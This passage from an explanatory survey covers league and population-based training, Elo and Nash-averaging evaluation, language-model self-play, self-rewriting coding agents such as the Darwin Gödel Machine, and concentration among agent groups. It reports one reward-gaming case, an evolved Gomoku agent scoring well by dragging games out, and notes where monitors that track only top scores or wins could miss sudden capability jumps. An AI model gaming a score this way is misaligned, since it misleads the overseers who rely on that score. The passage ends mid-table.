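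A more direct way to measure progress is to save old versions of an agent and have the new version play them. DeepMind built AlphaStar's training around this idea.

### The AlphaStar league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, each seeing only part of the map. They choose among three races with different units, and no strategy beats all the others. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded human games. These agents were better than 84% of ranked human players. Reinforcement learning then improved them, mainly with a reward for the result of each game.

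In a game like this, simple self-play can go in circles even though each version beats the one before it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that prefers rock will lose to a new version that prefers paper, which will lose to one that prefers scissors, which will lose to rock. One remedy, fictitious self-play, is to play against a mixture of all earlier versions. DeepMind found that this was not enough to produce strong agents either, partly because it wastes many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats.

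Vinyals and colleagues therefore built a league. At intervals, the system saved a frozen copy of each learning agent as a new "player", which could serve as an opponent from then on. Twelve agents learned at the same time, and they were of three types:

| Type | Number | Main opponents | Return to the imitation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one per race | Themselves and all past players | Never |
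| Main exploiters | 3, one per race | The current main agents | Whenever a copy joins the league |
| League exploiters | 6, two per race | All past players | 25% of the time when a copy joins |

A main agent in the AlphaStar league played 35% of its games in self-play, 50% against past players of every kind, and 15% against earlier main agents it could no longer beat and against past main exploiters.

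Win rates determined which past player it met. If $x_B$ is the probability that the learning agent beats player $B$, the system chose $B$ with probability

$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)},$$

where the sum covers all the candidates. The usual choice was $f(x)=(1-x)^k$, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly when $k$ is larger. Suppose an agent beats three players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With $k=2$, it meets them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games, and it never meets a player that it always beats.

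This rule can waste games on opponents that are far too strong, so main exploiters and struggling main agents used $f(x)=x(1-x)$, which is largest for evenly matched opponents. An agent using it would face the same three players in 18%, 50% and 32% of its games.

By design, a main agent had to do well against every opponent, while a main exploiter only had to find a flaw in the current main agents. A frozen copy of an exploiter joined the league once the exploiter beat all its targets in more than 70% of games, or when its time ran out. A main exploiter then went back to the imitation stage so that it could look for a different flaw, while the main agents could practise against its frozen copy. Main agents also received extra rewards for following opening strategies sampled from human games, so they kept practising strategies they might otherwise have dropped.

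Beating the main agent with one surprise strategy does not make an exploiter more capable in general, just as being the only agent to pass a test does not. But the win does reveal a flaw in the main agent.

Training ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. To measure progress, Vinyals and colleagues had all of them play one another and also tested the main agents against 17 strategies kept out of training. The main agents improved steadily on both measures. The main exploiters did worse over time, even though each started from the same imitation stage as its predecessors. This suggests that flaws in the main agents became harder to find. On the public game server, the final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

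Smaller experiments with one race and one map help show what the league contributed. Pure self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, and a mixture of self-play and the opponent selection described above reached 1,540. But the self-play agent won an average of only 46% of games against the earlier version that beat it most often, compared with 71% for the agent trained on the mixture. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

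The balance between the types is fragile. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a re-implementation of AlphaStar by a group with less computing power, reports that keeping AlphaStar's number of training steps would have taken more than 10 days for each exploiter's training period. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the problem grew worse as training went on. The main agent never restarted, so each new exploiter had the same short time to close a larger gap. A later project, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave exploiters specific goals and reports that they became much better at finding weaknesses.

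### Copying the best agents

The league kept its agents different, whereas an earlier DeepMind system replaced weak agents with copies of better ones. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which teams of two try to take each other's flag and carry it home. The reward for winning came too rarely for the agents to learn from it alone, so each agent had its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent.

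Population-based training adjusted these rewards as well as the agents. At intervals, the system compared each agent with another chosen at random and used their Elo ratings to estimate which would win. If the agent was weaker, it received the other's network weights, internal rewards and training settings. (The threshold was a 70% chance of winning, although the paper is unclear about which agent this refers to.) The system then raised or lowered some of the copied rewards and settings by 20%, and the agent trained for at least 1,000 games before it could copy again.

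A gain spreads quickly this way. Suppose one agent out of 30 finds a much better policy, and in each round every agent compares itself with one other agent and copies that agent if it is better. On average, the number of agents with the new policy grows from 1 to 2, then to about 4, 7, 13 and 21. After five rounds, most agents have it, and the leader's capability gap has dropped to about zero.

Copying also makes monitoring harder. An agent's rating can jump because it received another agent's weights, and an observer without the copying log could mistake the jump for a breakthrough. With the log, the observer could tell which agent first made the gain and which agents inherited it.

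Copying stronger agents reduces variety in the population, which Jaderberg and colleagues list as a limit of their method, along with its greediness. A weaker agent may be developing a strategy that would later become stronger, but copying overwrites it. A population that has converged can also share a weakness that its own games never expose. Two professional game testers played a pair of the trained agents on one complicated map, and after six hours of practice they could win consistently. They had mapped the agents' usual routes and learned to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

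### Elo ratings and circular results

Both DeepMind systems used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted chance that $i$ wins is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

Equal Elo ratings give each player a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated player a 64% chance and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, the winner gains points in proportion to how unexpected the win was, and the loser loses the same number. If the maximum gain is set to 32 points, a common choice, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal opponent, but a favourite with a 91% chance gains only about 3 for a win.

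In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues analysed when Elo ratings mislead. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Elo ratings settle when each agent's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. Each agent wins 70% against one opponent and 30% against the other, so each wins half its games overall and all three get equal ratings. The ratings then predict 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

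A weak agent, D, now joins the other three. B and C beat it in 70% of games, but A has found a way to exploit it and wins 99%.

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 99% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 70% |
| D | 1% | 30% | 30% | – |

If every pair plays equally often and B and C have ratings of 1,500, A settles at about 1,556 and D at about 1,280. A becomes the top-rated agent without any change in its results against B and C. If ten identical copies of D take part, A's lead over B and C grows to about 264 points. Based on these ratings, A would be expected to beat C in 82% of games, but C beats A in 70%.

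Balduzzi and colleagues point out that using Elo ratings to guide population-based training can cause problems. Copying fills the population with near-identical agents, so an agent that happens to beat the most copied policy may get a rating that overstates its general strength, and the system will then copy that agent too.

The full table of results reveals the circle at once. There is also an exact test. Elo ratings can reproduce the results of three agents only if

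$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}+\ln\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}}+\ln\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}}=0,$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. In the example each term is about 0.85, so the sum is about 2.54.

In practice, three players can form a circle in which each usually beats the next. Balduzzi and colleagues found one among three Go programs, which were a version of AlphaGo that used a value network, a version that used a policy network, and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. In the AlphaStar league, Vinyals and colleagues counted circles of three in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Around 3,000,000 of these included at least one exploiter, and only around 200 were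 made up entirely of main agents. A single rating therefore summarises the main agents reasonably well but the exploiters poorly.

One improvement, multidimensional Elo, gives each agent extra numbers that describe which opponents its style suits. It predicted the right favourite in all three Go pairings. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that adding copies of an agent can still distort the ratings.

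Balduzzi and colleagues designed another method, Nash averaging, so that adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings. It treats the table of results as a game between two imaginary players. Each player chooses a mix of agents, such as half A and half B, and tries to beat the other's mix. The payoff is the average log-odds of winning, where a probability $p$ has log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A Nash equilibrium is a mix that no other mix can beat on average. If there are several, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average log-odds of beating the agents in that mix.

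For the four agents above, the mix is one third each of A, B and C, and no D. A, B and C all score 0, and D scores about −2.1. Adding ten copies of D leaves these scores unchanged because D has no weight in the mix. Vinyals and colleagues used such a mix to follow the AlphaStar league over time. Most of the weight went to recent players, which suggests that new strategies were better than old ones and that the league was not cycling through the same strategies. One player entered the mix when it joined the league on day 20 and stayed until newer agents completely dominated it five days later.

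Nash averaging can be very sensitive to small changes in win rates. Suppose A improves until it wins 49% of its games against C instead of 30%. The mix becomes about 49% A, 49% C and 2% B, and all three still score 0. If A wins 51%, it beats both B and C more often than not, so the mix becomes A alone. B's score then drops from 0 to −0.85, although none of B's results have changed. With 100 games per pairing, luck alone could easily produce a two-point difference.

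Nash averaging also sets how much each opponent counts, and Balduzzi and colleagues accept that a user may have good reason to weight them differently. Someone who expects to meet many agents like D should prefer A, and A's high Elo rating is informative for them. The results depend on which agents took part, and a weakness that none of them can exploit will not appear. Filling in a complete table for 900 players, with 100 games for each of the 404,550 pairings, would also take more than 40 million games. Like Elo, Nash averaging only compares agents with one another, so it can't show whether the whole population has improved at anything outside the game.

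### Self-play between language models

Outside tests matter again for language models trained on games, because developers usually want them to learn something more useful than the game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model play tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against itself, using the same weights for both sides. They then tested it on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, that were not used in its training. The average score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

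This is a clearer gain than the hide-and-seek agents showed on their outside tests, but it is less certain how far it generalizes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved by only 2.0 points, so part of the larger gain may come from things that other training also teaches.

Liu and colleagues found two ways for this training to go wrong. Against fixed opponents, the model learned to exploit their particular habits and did not develop more general skills. In self-play, it could stop reasoning altogether. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the player who moves first has an advantage. Suppose the first player averages a reward of +0.4 and the second −0.4. If training compares both with zero, an ordinary game by the first player looks good and an ordinary game by the second looks bad. Liu and colleagues instead kept a separate running average $b$ for each game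 and role, and trained on

$$A = R - b_{\text{game, role}},$$

where $R$ is the reward. A draw then counts as 0.4 below expectation for the first player and 0.4 above it for the second. Without these separate averages, the model gradually gave up reasoning after 200 training steps and left its reasoning sections empty. Because the two sides shared their weights, neither could pull ahead of the other through training, and both deteriorated together.

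In other systems, one side sets questions and the other answers them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a single model for both jobs, and its tasks are in programming because a computer can check the answers. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and the solver begin as copies of the same model and then train separately. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for easy questions, which should lead it to set harder ones.

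A proposer and solver can stall if one gets too far ahead of the other. Dr. Zero's solver learns through GRPO, so it learns nothing from a question when all its attempts get the same score. If the solver succeeds half the time, a group of eight attempts will include both successes and failures 99% of the time. This drops to 34% at a success rate of 95%, and to 8% at a success rate of 1%. The solver therefore learns little from questions that are far too easy or far too hard, much as AlphaStar's exploiters learned little from opponents they could not beat. A steady success rate near 50% does not prove that the solver is improving, because the questions may not have become harder. As before, checking for improvement requires tasks from outside the pair's training.

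*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of playing against past versions to Core War, a game in which small programs share one computer memory and each is written to make the others crash. A language model writes and revises the programs, and each new one has to compete with all of its predecessors, as in fictitious self-play. Later programs became more robust in general, and separate runs, which had no contact with one another, produced programs that behaved more and more alike. Similar behaviour in two agents is therefore weak evidence that one copied the other, since the same competitive pressure may have produced it in both.

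## Coding agents that rewrite themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

A coding agent writes and repairs software, so it can also rewrite its own harness, the software that includes its instructions and tools. Several recent systems have agents do this repeatedly, each producing dozens of agents that share one model and differ only in their harnesses. The model's weights never change, so an agent given a copy of the most capable agent's harness would be equally capable.

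### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system (DGM for short) starts with an archive that holds one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats these steps:

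1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child takes a test of 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it takes 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the most promising children take a further 140.
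5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score and few working children. In a simplified version, an agent's weight in the draw is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. One that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.3, so it is six times as likely to be picked. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being picked, so a low-scoring agent can still have high-scoring descendants, whereas population-based training would probably have overwritten it. The agents can't change the rules for picking parents and keeping children. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications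 is also editable.

### The reported gains

In the results from May 2025, 80 rounds raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%, with agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the best score on 50 tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, with o3-mini solving the tasks. The same agent scored 30.7% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, while the starting agent scored about the same on both sets (14.0% and 14.2%). Some of this drop probably occurred because picking the best of many agents on a small test inflates the best score. The agents had also designed their new features after reading logs from some of the 50 tasks, so the features may have suited those tasks better than others.

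Many of the changes were practical. The agents learned to view a file by line numbers, to replace a single string instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Part of the gain comes from these extra attempts and would disappear in a comparison that allowed every agent the same number.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions:

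| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to matter most, since the version without one barely improved. Letting improved agents make the modifications also seems to help. In the full system, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. Three complete runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences from the simpler versions are larger than the full system's variation between runs, though it is less clear how much the simpler versions vary.

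Because the gains are in the harness, they can transfer to another model, but their size varies widely. The harness evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. The one evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the same Claude model only from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three tasks out of 225. Which of two such agents performs better may therefore depend on the model they both run.

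### Why branches drift apart

A DGM child inherits code from a single parent. If one branch develops a better editing tool and another develops a way to check its own patches, no descendant has both unless one branch develops the other's feature independently. Even when two branches add the same feature, they may implement it differently and get very different results. The population therefore becomes more varied over time, and useful features can remain confined to weak agents.

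Current scores are also a poor guide to which branch will do best, so an observer who watches only the top scorers can easily miss the agent whose descendants will overtake them. On SWE-bench, the line that led to the best agent twice produced a child that scored below its parent, in rounds 4 and 56, before it beat every earlier agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the Huxley-Gödel paper showing that, on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the clade-based estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with how productive the clades actually were, compared with 0.285 for the DGM's estimate.

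### Sharing what the branches find

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let branches learn from each other. Their system, GEA, picks two parents at a time. It ranks every agent $i$ by

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha_i\sqrt{\text{nov}_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's success rate and $\text{nov}_i$ measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of its four most similar peers. Of two agents with the same success rate, one that is four times as novel gets twice the score. Both parents then see a shared pool of evidence, which holds each parent's past code changes and the log, patch and result from one task it failed. Each parent produces one child, which still inherits its code from that parent but can copy ideas from the other.

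Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own version of the DGM, giving both the same number of agents and the same sequence of models:

| SWE-bench Verified | DGM | GEA |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Third-best agent | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| Fifth-best agent | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Distance from best to fifth | 11.7 points | 12.7 points |

On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent scored 68.3% and GEA's scored 88.3%. Of nine important tools that appeared during the SWE-bench runs, GEA's best agent had eight and the DGM's had five. The DGM population had found the other four too, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent. Sharing also sped up repairs. When Weng and colleagues put a bug into an agent's harness, fixing it took an average of 1.4 rounds with evidence from a healthy partner and 5 rounds without it.

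The size of GEA's lead is uncertain. The comparison appears to rest on a single run of each method, which cost around $13,000 on SWE-bench. The two headline scores may also come from different sets of tasks. The DGM's 56.7% matches 34 of 60 tasks and GEA's 71.0% matches 355 of 500, but neither score is possible from one pass over the other number of tasks. GEA's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% also includes a late switch from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5, although the DGM made the same switch.

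In GEA, each parent still sees the experience of only one other agent. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced population-centered evolution (PCE), which uses the experience of the whole population. Before a parent changes its code, a separate agent compares how all earlier agents handled one task. It then gives the parent a count of the outcomes, an observation of at most 60 words and up to three files worth checking.

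There were 17 records of agents attempting one repair to Django, a web framework. Six agents had solved the task, ten had submitted an empty patch and one had changed only the tests. Earlier agents had tried allowing more retries, which didn't reliably help. The diagnosis based on this information was that the parent could finish without checking whether it had produced a patch, and the child added that check. The parent's log alone would have shown a single failure, but not that most of the population failed in the same way.

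Yan and colleagues ran GEA and PCE with the same DeepSeek models and the same starting harness, twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. Each run produced up to 20 children over ten generations. The table gives the number of tasks solved, out of 60, among the children that took the full test.

| Benchmark | Method and run | Worst child | Median child | Best child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | GEA 1 | 19 | 39 | 43 |
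| SWE-bench | GEA 2 | 13 | 32.5 | 41 |
| SWE-bench | PCE 1 | 34 | 41 | 45 |
| SWE-bench | PCE 2 | 29 | 40 | 45 |
| Polyglot | GEA 1 | 41 | 47.5 | 54 |
| Polyglot | GEA 2 | 32 | 43 | 51 |
| Polyglot | GEA 3 | 36 | 40.5 | 49 |
| Polyglot | PCE 1 | 34 | 48.5 | 60 |
| Polyglot | PCE 2 | 37 | 56 | 59 |
| Polyglot | PCE 3 | 38 | 55.5 | 60 |

The best child in every PCE run scored higher than the best child in any GEA run on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench, part of these scores was luck. When Yan and colleagues retested the best children from the first runs five times on the same tasks, GEA's score fell from 71.7% to 66.3% and PCE's from 75.0% to 70.3%. On 140 SWE-bench tasks that the agents had not seen during evolution, GEA's best child solved 98 and PCE's solved 102, a difference that luck could easily explain. The evidence is clearer on Polyglot, where GEA's best child solved 149 of 165 unseen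 tasks and PCE's solved 160.

It is much less clear that sharing narrows the gap between agents. GEA's best and fifth-best agents were about as far apart as the DGM's. The gap between the best and worst children was smaller with PCE than with GEA on SWE-bench, but larger on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, the leader beat the median child by an average of 4.5 tasks with PCE and about 6 with GEA. On Polyglot, the average margins were about 6 and 8 tasks, respectively. The individual runs overlap, however. It makes sense that sharing would not clearly narrow the gap, because new children benefit from what the population has learned, while none of these systems goes back to improve the weaker agents already in the archive.

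Yan and colleagues do report that PCE narrows a different gap, between the best agent's score and the population's coverage, which is the share of tasks that at least one agent has solved. On SWE-bench, the gap was 14.2 points with GEA and 10.0 with PCE. On Polyglot, it was 14.4 with GEA and 0.6 with PCE. As with sole passes, luck can create such a gap even if the agents do not differ. In the retests on Polyglot, GEA's best agent averaged 92.0% but solved each of the 60 tasks in at least one of its five attempts. Luck alone does not explain the large fall on Polyglot, since a single PCE agent solved every task in two of the three runs.

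The largest improvements in PCE also started from unremarkable agents. In each Polyglot run, one child solved 17 to 19 more tasks than its parent, whose score was below the population's median. The largest such jump in the GEA runs was 6 to 8 tasks. A monitor that tests only the leading agents' new versions could therefore miss the biggest change in the population.

### Whether a higher score means a new capability

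Ban and colleagues argue that developers of self-improving agents rely too much on three signs: the agent accumulates artifacts, the artifacts change its behaviour, and its score goes up. They propose five properties to check instead, and tested these on agents that play Gomoku, a two-player game won by the first to place five stones in a row on a 15 × 15 board.

| Property | Question | Evidence |
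|---|---|---|
| Artifact formation | Has the agent stored something that its later decisions use? | Records of calls |
| Behavioural activation | Does the artifact change the agent's moves by more than chance? | Single positions |
| Task-relation realization | Are its legal moves better? | Single positions |
| Boundary-safe reuse | In real play, does the benefit survive the rest of the system? | Whole games |
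| Capability extension | Do later versions keep old benefits and add new ones? | Successive versions |

An agent has formed a capability, on this definition, if it has the first four properties. The fifth only applies after that.

Ban and colleagues tested single positions, whole games and successive versions of each system. They used 120 positions based on hand-made tactical puzzles and 1,756 from recorded games. A program listed the acceptable moves in each position, such as completing five in a row or blocking an opponent who is about to. Each system also played 20 games against a program that looks two moves ahead. To compare successive versions, the researchers counted which positions each version newly passed and which it no longer passed. They tested three methods this way, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each failed at a different point.

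#### Reflexion

Reflexion has the model write a short lesson after each game and read its lessons before every later move. Ban and colleagues tested six sets of seven lessons. On the 1,756 positions from games, the share of acceptable moves rose from 8.0% without lessons to between 9.2% and 10.3% with them. But without lessons, about half of the model's moves were illegal, mostly because it tried to play on occupied points. The pass rate is therefore a product:

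$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{legal}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{legal}).$$

Without lessons, 49.8% of the model's moves were legal and 16.0% of those were good, so 8.0% of all its moves were good. With the most successful set of lessons, the legal share rose to 83.5%, but the share of legal moves that were good fell to 12.3%, which made 10.3% of all moves good. None of the six sets raised the share of legal moves that were good, in either group of positions.

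This could happen without the model getting worse at choosing moves if the newly legal moves came in harder positions. Ban and colleagues checked two of the sets on only the positions where the model played legally both with and without lessons. It passed 12 fewer of these positions with one set and 19 fewer with the other, so harder positions do not explain the result.

Ban and colleagues don't count legal play as a capability, because even a useless move can be legal. By their definition, the lessons made the agent better at following the rules but did not improve its play. Someone could reasonably object that playing legally is itself a capability, since an agent that keeps choosing occupied points can hardly play at all.

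#### Voyager

Voyager stores what it learns as small programs called skills. The agent also writes a script that selects which skill to use. Compared with its first-round skills, the full system passed 459 more positions and failed 73 that it had passed before. It also learned to build an "open four", a row of four with both ends free, which wins on the next turn unless the opponent wins first. It built one in all 20 games, up from none.

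Yet Voyager lost all 20 games. In each one it had a chance to win immediately, but its script checked for the opponent's threats first and stopped there. Voyager therefore blocked one of the opponent's two winning points and lost at the other. Checking for its own win first would have fixed this.

The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent failures, but they do show that the script has this fault. The skill that tries to build open threes seems to have been harmful more generally, at least with this script. Without it, Voyager won all 20 games and passed 1,345 of the single positions instead of 1,076. Ban and colleagues' own results therefore partly contradict their claim that each component was sound and only the combination failed.

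A fault like this can also hide how close an agent is to a large jump in ability. Voyager could already detect winning moves, and swapping two checks would have let it play them. After that swap, a monitor that tracked only wins would have shown a sudden new ability, although most of the necessary code had been there for some time.

#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Gomoku version of the DGM, a model rewrites the code that chooses moves. The table shows the main line of descendants from the initial version, P0.

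| Version | Score during evolution | Positions passed | Wins, unfinished games and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | – | 48.7% | 20, 0, 0 |
| OB-1 | 150.4 | 78.6% | 0, 0, 20 |
| OB-2 | 275.2 | 70.7% | 15, 0, 5 |
| OB-3 | 347.0 | 70.5% | 19, 0, 1 |
| OB-5 | 357.8 | 64.6% | 9, 11, 0 |
| OB-6 | 312.6 | 63.0% | 0, 11, 9 |
| OB-7 | 312.6 | 63.0% | 0, 11, 9 |

OB-3 passed 522 positions that P0 had failed, failed 139 that P0 had passed, and took all 19 of its chances to win in one move. It therefore had the first four properties, and Ban and colleagues conclude that it had formed a capability. After that, the line declined and then barely changed. OB-5 lost 103 positions and OB-6 lost another 29, and neither gained any. OB-7 gained one and lost none, and it chose a different move from OB-6 in only one of a larger set of 7,234 positions.

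The score that guided evolution showed little sign of this. It rose from OB-3 to OB-5, while wins in the later test fell from 19 to 9, and it ended at 312.6, below OB-3's 347.0 but about twice OB-1's score. This happened because the score included the average length of games against the strongest opponent. An extra 150 moves per game added as much to the score as going from losing every game to winning every game, so an agent could score well by dragging games out.

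OB-3 is an odd example of a new capability, though, because it improved on the positions but won one game fewer than P0, which had won all 20 before evolution began. OB-1 passed more positions than any other version and lost every game, so choosing acceptable moves in isolated positions is clearly different from winning games against this opponent. The results therefore do not show that OB-3 became a better player.

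#### How far the board game generalizes

Gomoku makes these tests possible because researchers can restore any position exactly, and a program can decide which moves are acceptable. Open-ended work usually has no list of acceptable steps. A programmer may repair the same fault in many ways, and whether an early step was useful may only become clear much later. Ban and colleagues suggest that the same failures could occur in agents that operate a computer's screen, such as when one skill closes a page that another has just opened, but they have not tested this.

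The study also covers only one model and one evolved system for most of the methods, so it cannot show how common each failure is. In the original DGM, a better coding agent may also become better at improving itself, whereas in the Gomoku DGM, better code for choosing moves does not make the system better at editing code. The results therefore do not show that the original DGM's gains on coding tasks were illusory, but they do show that a rising score, even with changed behaviour, is not enough to establish a new capability.

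One part of the method that carries over easily to coding agents is counting the tasks gained and lost between versions instead of comparing only total scores. A version that gains 20 tasks and loses 20 has the same score as before but solves a different set of tasks. Each task would need several attempts by both versions to rule out luck.

### Testing evolved skills on unseen tasks

A more common check is to test an agent's skills on tasks that weren't used to create them. Lin, Liu and colleagues did this in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (September 2026) with agents that trade in simulated markets built partly from real trading data. The agents had five opportunities to update their memories or skills. The researchers froze a copy of each agent before the first update and after each one, then tested it on separate tasks with and without its stored memories or skills.

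Many gains did not carry over to different conditions. On new tasks that resembled the old ones, the method SkillOpt scored 0.763 above an agent that stored nothing, but it scored 0.273 below that agent when the market data was presented differently or the opposing traders changed. SkillGrad showed the same pattern. The strongest method, SkillBoost, beat that agent in both settings, by 1.597 and 0.537, and removing its skills lowered its score by 1.238.

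Lin and colleagues also looked for later losses like those in the Gomoku lineage. They had an agent learn one kind of task, then three others, and then retested it on the first. Even with SkillBoost, performance fell in 21.3% of cases, but it also fell in 23.6% for an agent that stored nothing, so much of this was ordinary variation. SkillOpt declined less often than the agent that stored nothing, but lost nearly twice as much when it did. An average over all tasks would hide these larger losses. When the researchers instead reversed a rule that the agents had learned, no method adapted reliably better than the agent that stored nothing.

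Tests during evolution were a weak guide to which changes were worth keeping. Lin and colleagues found that the agents' own validation results agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. When agents proposed four candidate skills instead of one, the best candidate was better, but the agents often failed to choose it, and performance under changed conditions fell by 1.463. Stricter rules for accepting a change cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but also made the agents miss a better candidate 16.5% of the time. The rules helped mainly by rejecting more changes, since they were no better at predicting which ones would work.

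## Groups of language-model agents in which a few members dominate

When agents work on a problem together, a few may do much of the work or steer the rest, even if every agent has the same model, prompt and tools. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) analyses more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of this kind. It reports that "intellectual elites", sets of agents with a large share of the activity, form in these groups and become more dominant as the groups get larger. Because all the agents in a group ran on one model, a difference in weights cannot explain the elites.

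### What counted as a contribution

Venkatesh and Cui took about 400 tasks from four benchmarks covering question answering, reasoning, software repair and planning. The groups ranged from 8 to 512 agents, and a language model generated more related tasks so that larger groups had enough to do. Agents communicated through one of seven networks. In a chain, each agent communicates only with its neighbours. In a star, all messages pass through one central agent, and in a fully connected group, every agent can reach every other. The other four were a tree, a hierarchy, a sparse mesh and a network in which agents consult peers with a high reputation. The main runs used GPT-4o-mini and lasted 20 steps. For comparison, other groups ran on Llama 3.1 70B or one of two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

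The unit of contribution is a claim, an intermediate result such as a proposed answer or a criticism. Suppose one agent proposes a solution, a second revises it, a third contradicts it, a fourth refines the revision, and a fifth merges the later versions into one. These five claims form a cascade, which is an initial claim and all the claims that descend from it. An agent's contribution is the number of claims it makes in a cascade, whatever their quality, so ten pointless objections count for more than the one claim that solves the task. A low count also doesn't show whether an agent was lazy, like some of the agents trained on a shared reward, or had nothing useful to add.

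### Measures of concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few agents account for most of a quantity, and its simplest measure is the top agent's share. If one agent in a group of ten makes 55 of 100 contributions and the other nine make 5 each, the top agent's share is 55%. The lowest possible value is 10% in a group of ten but 0.2% in a group of 500, so the share held by the most active 10% of agents is a better measure for comparing groups of different sizes.

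The Lorenz curve shows the whole distribution. With agents ranked from least to most active, it plots the share of contributions from the lowest 10%, the lowest 20%, and so on. If all agents contribute equally, the curve is a straight diagonal. In the example, the lowest 50% of agents make 25% of the contributions and the lowest 90% make 45%.

The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve. If agent $i$ makes $x_i$ contributions and the average of the $n$ agents is $\bar{x}$, it equals

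$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The dominant agent differs from each of the other nine by 50 contributions, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is $2 \times 9 \times 50 = 900$. The denominator is $2 \times 100 \times 10 = 2{,}000$, so the Gini coefficient is 0.45. It would be 0 if all ten agents contributed equally and 0.9 if one agent made all the contributions.

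Very different groups can have the same Gini coefficient. In the second group below, five agents make 19 contributions each and five make 1 each.

| | One dominant agent | Five dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Top agent's share | 55% | 19% |
| Share of the lowest five agents | 25% | 5% |
| Share of the lowest nine agents | 45% | 81% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Someone looking for a single leader would want the top agent's share as well as the Gini coefficient.

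### How dominant the elites were

Concentration increased with group size in Venkatesh and Cui's experiments:

| Agents in the group | Share of the top 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
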